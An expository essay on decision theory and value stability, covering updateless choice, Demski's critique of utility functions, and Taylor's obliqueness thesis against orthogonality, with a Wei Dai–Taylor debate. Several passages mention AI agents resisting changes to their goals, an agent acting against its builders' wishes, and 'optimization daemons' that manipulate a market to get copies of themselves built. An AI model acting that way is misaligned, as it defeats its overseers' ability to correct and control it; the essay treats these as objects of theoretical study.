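Some defenders of updateless choice think of an agent as an algorithm, not as a particular body or computer. The same algorithm could run in many possible worlds, so it may seem natural for the agent to choose one policy for all of them, including worlds with different digits of pi. A critic in a recent online exchange found it bizarre to ignore a known digit for this reason, and thought algorithms are just abstractions for describing physical processes. Wei Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he wasn't sure his updateless decision theory was on the right track.

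One can also accept the theory's advice without its talk of impossible worlds. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that an agent that pays Omega is cooperating with its past self. On this account, the agent pays for roughly the reason that people keep a promise after it has stopped being useful, and it needn't care about a world in which the digit is odd. Both accounts recommend the same acts, so an observer who sees the agent pay $1,000 can't tell which account is true of it.

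## Whether values stay fixed while reasoning improves

An agent with a fixed logical prior settles what it cares about before it does any mathematics, while other agents need mathematics to find out what they care about.

### A goal that depends on an unfinished computation

Suppose a woman leaves her estate to a hospital if the serial number of her watch is prime, and to a library if it isn't. Her executor wants only to carry out her wishes. The number is very long, and before trying to factor it, he thinks it is 70 percent likely to be prime.

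| Outcome | Utility if prime | Utility if not prime | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the hospital gets the money | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B: the library gets the money | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

If he had to choose now, he would choose A. If he then found a factor, A would be worth 0 to him and B would be worth 1, so he would switch to B. He would be following the same rule throughout, and his preference would change only because he had learned a fact about a number. An observer who saw only the two preferences might wrongly conclude that he no longer valued hospitals.

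A second executor simply prefers the hospital, but she knows that finding a factor would make her devoted to the library. Both executors switch from A to B if they find one, but only the first wants to look. He expects 0.7 if he chooses now and 1 if he calculates first, so he would give up as much as 0.3 to have the answer. By her present preferences, the second gets 1 if she chooses now and only 0.7 if she calculates first, so she would give up as much as 0.3 to avoid it. She resembles Gandhi in an example from Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*. He refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he expects that people would then die. So we can sometimes tell a better estimate from a change of values by asking whether the agent would have given something up to get the change or to prevent it.

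The first executor's problem is numerically the same as a choice between two free tickets, one that pays if the number is prime and one that pays if it isn't. We would normally say that the bettor knows he wants money but doesn't know how to get it. We could equally say that he doesn't yet know which ticket he wants. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Nesov made the general point that resolving logical uncertainty essentially resolves uncertainty about how the agent's utility is defined.

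An agent that is unsure of its own utility function needs a way to weigh the candidates against each other, as well as their probabilities. The table gives success the same utility whether or not the number is prime. If success counted three times as much when the number isn't prime, B would have an expected utility of 0.9 and the executor would choose it. He could never learn which weights to use by factoring the number. Equal weights are the obvious choice in this story, but someone torn between two moral theories has no obvious choice.

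The first executor has to care whether the number is really prime. An executor who had to obey whatever his calculator displayed would care only about the display, like the gambler whose bookmaker used a misprinted table. A participant in an online discussion of a similar case objected that calculation brings an agent closer to what it wants only if the agent already cares about logic. That is true of these two executors, who differ in what they are trying to do.

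### Preferences without fully described worlds

The executor's rule assigns a utility to every combination of number and outcome, even though he can't yet apply it. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues that a rational agent need not have any such rule. He opposes a view he calls reductive utility, which has three parts:

1. An agent's beliefs are about complete physical descriptions of the universe, which he calls worlds.
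2. Its preferences come from a function that assigns a utility to each world.
3. A program can compute that function to any desired accuracy.

On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and an agent values beauty, the agent's utility function must contain a beauty detector that works on arrangements of quarks.

The third part excludes some preferences that are easy to understand. Demski's example is an agent that gets 10 for pressing a button on any day, and −10 if it never presses it. We can write each possible history as a string with a 1 on the day of the first press and a 0 on every other day. A program that computes utilities must stop after reading finitely many digits. Suppose it reads a million zeros and prints −10, which is correct if the zeros go on forever. It will also print −10 if the agent first presses the button on the next day, when the correct answer is 10.

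Demski's alternative uses the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, in which an agent ranks propositions that need not describe a whole world. The theory treats tables and chairs the same way as quarks, and the agent only has to know how to revise its expectations over time.

The agent with the button can do this easily. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 1/4 to pressing the button on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. The table shows what it expects after some days without a press.

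| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

The agent can calculate every entry, although no program could calculate the utility of every whole history. Pressing the button is worth 10, so the agent will press it at once.

One reviewer of the post doubted that expectations are always much easier to compute. Suppose someone picks a program at random at the start, and the button is pressed on day *n* if the program stops after exactly *n* steps. We can compute the probability of any pattern of presses over a finite number of days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program stops, which no program can compute. The reviewer also asked whether anybody needs preferences of this kind.

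Demski would go further and let logical induction govern the agent's expectations. Garrabrant and colleagues show that their markets supply probabilities for statements and expected values for quantities the agent hasn't finished computing. Utility can be one of these quantities. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit, and its expectations become more coherent as it thinks.

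Coherence doesn't ensure that these expectations are correct. If delay brings some benefit, Demski's agent might put off pressing the button forever while always assigning a high probability to pressing it eventually. No finite number of days without a press would refute this belief. Demski accepts that the agent's builders might strongly object to what it did.

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory does not distinguish an agent's utilities from its estimates of them, so the agent may have no rule like the executor's to estimate. Demski thinks this suits human beings. Suppose someone is drawn both to a view from economics that only the enjoyment of individuals matters and to a hippie view that people and things have good or bad energy. He can't average the two views, because they are largely about different things. He has to work out how they fit together, and Demski sees no reason to assume that he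 will ever finish. The reviewer saw no reason to expect a theory of rationality to describe such work, and preferred to say that people's preferences change over time.

One commenter tried to settle the question by introspection. He had come to value honesty more than politeness, which felt to him more like a discovery about consequences than a change in values, though other people might naturally call it the latter. He used to think of a pleasant meeting as the start of working well together, but he came to see that people wouldn't work well together if nobody could mention unwelcome facts. Another commenter said that he does separate predictions from values when making a decision, by asking first what will probably happen and then how good it would be.

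### Orthogonality and obliqueness

Demski's proposal concerns what preferences are. A separate dispute concerns how they relate to intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (his term for a terminal value).

Yudkowsky split the thesis into a weak and a strong form. According to Arbital, the weak form holds that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that building an agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. The goal must be one an agent can pursue, which excludes, for example, making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

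The standard example is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If aliens paid people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason about them just as well. According to Arbital, it would count against the strong form if agents with some goals found it especially hard to *keep* those goals as they improved themselves.

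In 2024 Taylor proposed an alternative, the obliqueness thesis. She calls part of an agent orthogonal if it is basically independent of the agent's intelligence, and diagonal if it approaches a common result as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks that agents don't usually divide neatly into diagonal beliefs and orthogonal values, as a defender of orthogonality might expect. Some parts are oblique, which means they change as the agent gets more intelligent but don't all end up the same. She guessed that values are about three degrees from diagonal, though she admitted that it was unclear what question she was answering.

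One of Taylor's arguments is that some combinations of intelligence and preference are more natural than others. An agent with little intelligence can't have the coherent preferences that expected utility theory describes, because they take too much computing. A highly intelligent agent will tend to have something close to them, since it would otherwise be open to exploitation. This seems right, but it concerns the form of an agent's preferences more than their content. An agent with coherent preferences can still rank paperclips above people, or the reverse, and Taylor uses this point to argue that goals don't all converge.

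Taylor also notes that Yudkowsky's example asks people to imagine wanting paperclips by supposing that aliens will pay for them. The substitution works because an observer can explain the same behavior by either an unusual belief or an unusual value. But people's views about what aliens would reward, and about what counts as a paperclip, would change as they learned more. If such beliefs can stand in for values, she argues, we should expect the values to change too.

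### The argument from logical induction

Taylor's most precise argument uses logical induction. It has five steps:

1. Real agents have limited computing power, so a theory of intelligence has to describe how they reason about what they haven't worked out. Taylor regards logical induction as one of the best theoretical models of doing this well in the long run.
2. Logical inductors can settle on different prices for an undecidable sentence, however long they think. These prices are therefore not diagonal.
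3. The prices still move with thought, because they have to become consistent with one another and with whatever the prover establishes. They are therefore not orthogonal either.
4. It is hard to know ahead of time which sentences are undecidable, so nobody can simply collect them and hold their prices fixed.
5. Since an observer can trade probability against utility, the prices that logic leaves free are in some respects like values.

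Taylor suggests adding a symbol for utility to the agent's language, which makes it easier to see how this would work. Suppose the language includes the word "good", and one axiom is that outcomes alike in certain respects are either both good or both not good. The agent prefers whichever outcome is more likely to be good. At first the market prices "A is good" at $0.70 and "B is good" at $0.40, so the agent prefers A. Once the prover shows that A and B are alike in those respects, the two prices have to approach each other, and the agent stops preferring A.

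If the axioms never determine whether A is good, the common price may settle at $0.55 in one agent's market and $0.65 in another's. If both markets end up pricing "C is good" at $0.60, the first agent will prefer C to A and the second will prefer A to C. Reasoning has changed both agents' preferences but has not made them agree.

The second and third steps rest on theorems, and the fourth on a familiar fact about mathematics. The fifth is weaker, because the trade between probability and utility shows only that an observer can describe one agent in several ways. It doesn't show that every belief that logic leaves open is a value. Taylor acknowledges that someone could treat values and one part of an agent's beliefs as fixed and let the rest change with reasoning, but she doubts that anyone can separate the fixed part from the rest.

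### Better estimates or new values

A defender of fixed values can point out that every price in a logical inductor converges. The prover and the program that sets the prices are both fixed from the start, so the limit of the price of "A is good" is fixed too, although nobody knows it. We could call this limit the agent's real value for A and every price an estimate of it. The agent would then be like the first executor, except that its computation never ends.

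The test of what an agent would pay for supports this reading. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors trust their own future beliefs. An agent that trusted its later prices for "A is good" would, like the first executor, have a reason to pay for more time to think and no reason to pay to avoid it.

But unlike the executor's answer, the final price has no independent standard of correctness. If the executor misses a factor, anyone who finds it can show him his mistake. If the market's designer had listed the traders in a different order, the price might have settled at $0.65 instead of $0.55. Neither price contradicts an axiom, so nobody could show the agent that it had ended up with the wrong one. We can say that the agent wanted $0.55 worth of A all along, but then what it wanted depends on details of how it reasons, which is close to what Taylor claims. Her argument makes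 it hard to specify the agent's values separately from its reasoning, though it doesn't show that those values must change.

If "A is good" is undecidable, a designer can add it as an axiom instead of leaving the market to price it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on such a statement gives another logical inductor, now for the larger set of axioms. The price of "A is good" is then $1, and the rest of the market can go on improving. So logical induction doesn't rule out agents with fixed values or refute the weak form of orthogonality.

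Fixing values early is risky, though. Suppose the designer adds "A is good and B is not" before anyone knows that A and B are alike in the relevant respects. The axioms are now inconsistent, so the criterion will eventually allow any prices, as it did when the prover contradicted itself about 391. To avoid this, the designer would have had to work out some of the logic before choosing the values.

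### The defence of a clean separation

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defends the separation with David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. People can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether it is better to be outside. Similarly, the agent that makes paperclips only needs to answer two questions of fact: how many paperclips a plan would produce, and which plan would produce a lot of them. A better reasoner answers these more accurately and still prefers more paperclips to fewer.

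The agent also has a reason to keep its goal. If it rewrote itself to care about people, it would make fewer paperclips, which is bad by its current standard. Taylor agrees that agents tend to resist such changes, and notes that even a logical inductor can't keep changing its opinions about undecidable sentences. But in her model, values drift as a side effect of thinking, which the agent has other reasons to do.

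Arbital also points to mathematical descriptions of agents that can pursue any goal, which show that any goal is compatible in principle with perfect reasoning. These agents are larger than their environments and need enormous computing power, but Arbital argues that there is no known reason why only some goals should have workable smaller versions. Taylor thinks arguments from unlimited agents do not address the question, since every real agent has limited resources.

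Taylor replies to the paperclip example that learning changes the concepts in which an agent states its goal. People valued food and company long before they knew any physics, and physics doesn't mention either. If a new theory kept everything in the old one and only added detail, the agent could translate its goal exactly, but Taylor doubts that real cases are this simple. She compares them to finding that a house has more rooms than expected, connected in different ways. Someone who had wanted the room next to the kitchen painted blue might discover that there are two such rooms.

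The reviewer of Demski's post thought an agent could avoid this difficulty if its utility function were about people or paperclips from the start and it learned physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave. This would probably work for most ordinary purposes, because few everyday objects are borderline paperclips. It is less likely to work for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, because that agent has a strong reason to make them as small as it can. It will soon have to decide whether a bent chain of atoms that could never hold paper is a paperclip.

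Taylor also argues that thinking leads people to notice symmetries and adjust their values to fit. For example, some people believe their identity depends on being made of particular atoms. Others object that this view distinguishes between identical configurations, and Taylor thinks people who have considered the question at length are more likely to agree with the objection. She finds it hard to describe such a change as learning a fact while one's values stay constant. One could say that these people always wanted to treat like cases alike and have now learned which cases are alike. People who enjoy such arguments may also spend more time on them, in which case the pattern wouldn't show that thinking changes anyone's values.

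### Wei Dai's reply

In a comment on Taylor's argument, Wei Dai asked what difference it made in practice. He reasoned that if the most intelligent agents don't all end up with the same values, and people hold or ought to hold only some of those values, then giving AI systems the right goals seems as important as ever. He added that Yudkowsky had allowed for similar complications with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

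Taylor answered that it was less important, because people have less influence over the result than the orthogonality thesis suggests. The things they can influence don't have the same form as their present values, so somebody has to translate those values, and the translation will differ from the original. She also thought that people who speak of "our" extrapolated volition assume there is one definite thing to extrapolate. Even with an exact definition, we would be uncertain about what it implied, and logical induction never resolves some of that uncertainty.

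Wei Dai then asked whether she meant that people's current values are their real ones, so people may have to choose between keeping those values and building a superintelligence. She said this was close to her view. She doubted that existing human values could survive such a large increase in intelligence, but thought people could have sensible preferences about modest increases and proceed step by step.

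He was not convinced that she could rule out the alternatives. There might be a general method for carrying any goal over from one set of concepts to another, and he thought the failure of attempts so far was very weak evidence against it. Since he was uncertain about so much, he wanted some trustworthy group to keep humanity's options open, for example by pausing AI development.

Taylor replied that one could look for the translation that distorts the old concepts least, but would first have to choose how to measure distortion. She thought that choice looked more like a preference than something rationality could settle. She also distrusted the argument for keeping options open, because people can always say that a plan to control the future might turn out to be essential, and some past plans of that kind went badly.

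Wei Dai and Taylor both allow that values may change with reflection and may not converge. Wei Dai's first point holds even if Taylor is right, because agents with different starting points will still end up in different places. Taylor's answer about influence depends on how much of the starting point remains, and her figure of three degrees is only a guess. Neither of them has proved whether a good translation exists.

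### What a proof could settle

A mathematical result could bear most directly on Taylor's fourth step. She says an orthogonal logical prior would be more plausible if somebody could get the properties of logical induction from a Bayesian system. Such a system would start with probabilities for mathematical statements and revise them by Bayes' rule whenever it learned a logical fact. Its starting probabilities would be a separate part of the agent that thinking didn't alter. Taylor reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried for some time to interpret logical induction this way and failed, but that doesn't prove it is impossible.

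*Is logic epistemically appropriate?* gives a reason why some agents might try to become Bayesian anyway. Let E be a statement the prover may soon establish, and H another statement. Suppose an agent now gives E a probability of 0.5 and "E and H" 0.4. By Bayes' rule, H should have a probability of 0.8 once the agent learns E. If the agent can predict that its price for H will instead be $0.60, it expects its later self to sell tickets for $0.60 that it now thinks will be worth $0.80. It can avoid this expected loss by rewriting itself to follow Bayes' rule.

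An agent that did so would derive all its later opinions from its present ones and from what it learned. It could no longer improve its present opinions just by thinking about them. An agent that trusted its future prices might keep the old method, since it would take the expected price of $0.60 as a reason to doubt the 0.8.

If somebody constructed a Bayesian system with the properties of logical induction, the fourth step would fail, at least for agents built that way. A proof that no such system exists would support Taylor, but only for agents that logical induction describes well. She would also want any proposed separation to withstand what she calls optimization daemons, which are processes inside a system that take it over to pursue their own goals. An example is a trader that manipulates a market's prices to get somebody to build a copy of the trader in the outside world.

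Neither result would settle the fifth step, because a theorem about prices can't show which prices are values. An observer could still look at what the agent would give up to keep thinking, or to stop. That test works only if the agent can roughly predict how thinking would change its preferences, and few people at twenty could have said what they would care about after thirty more years of thought.
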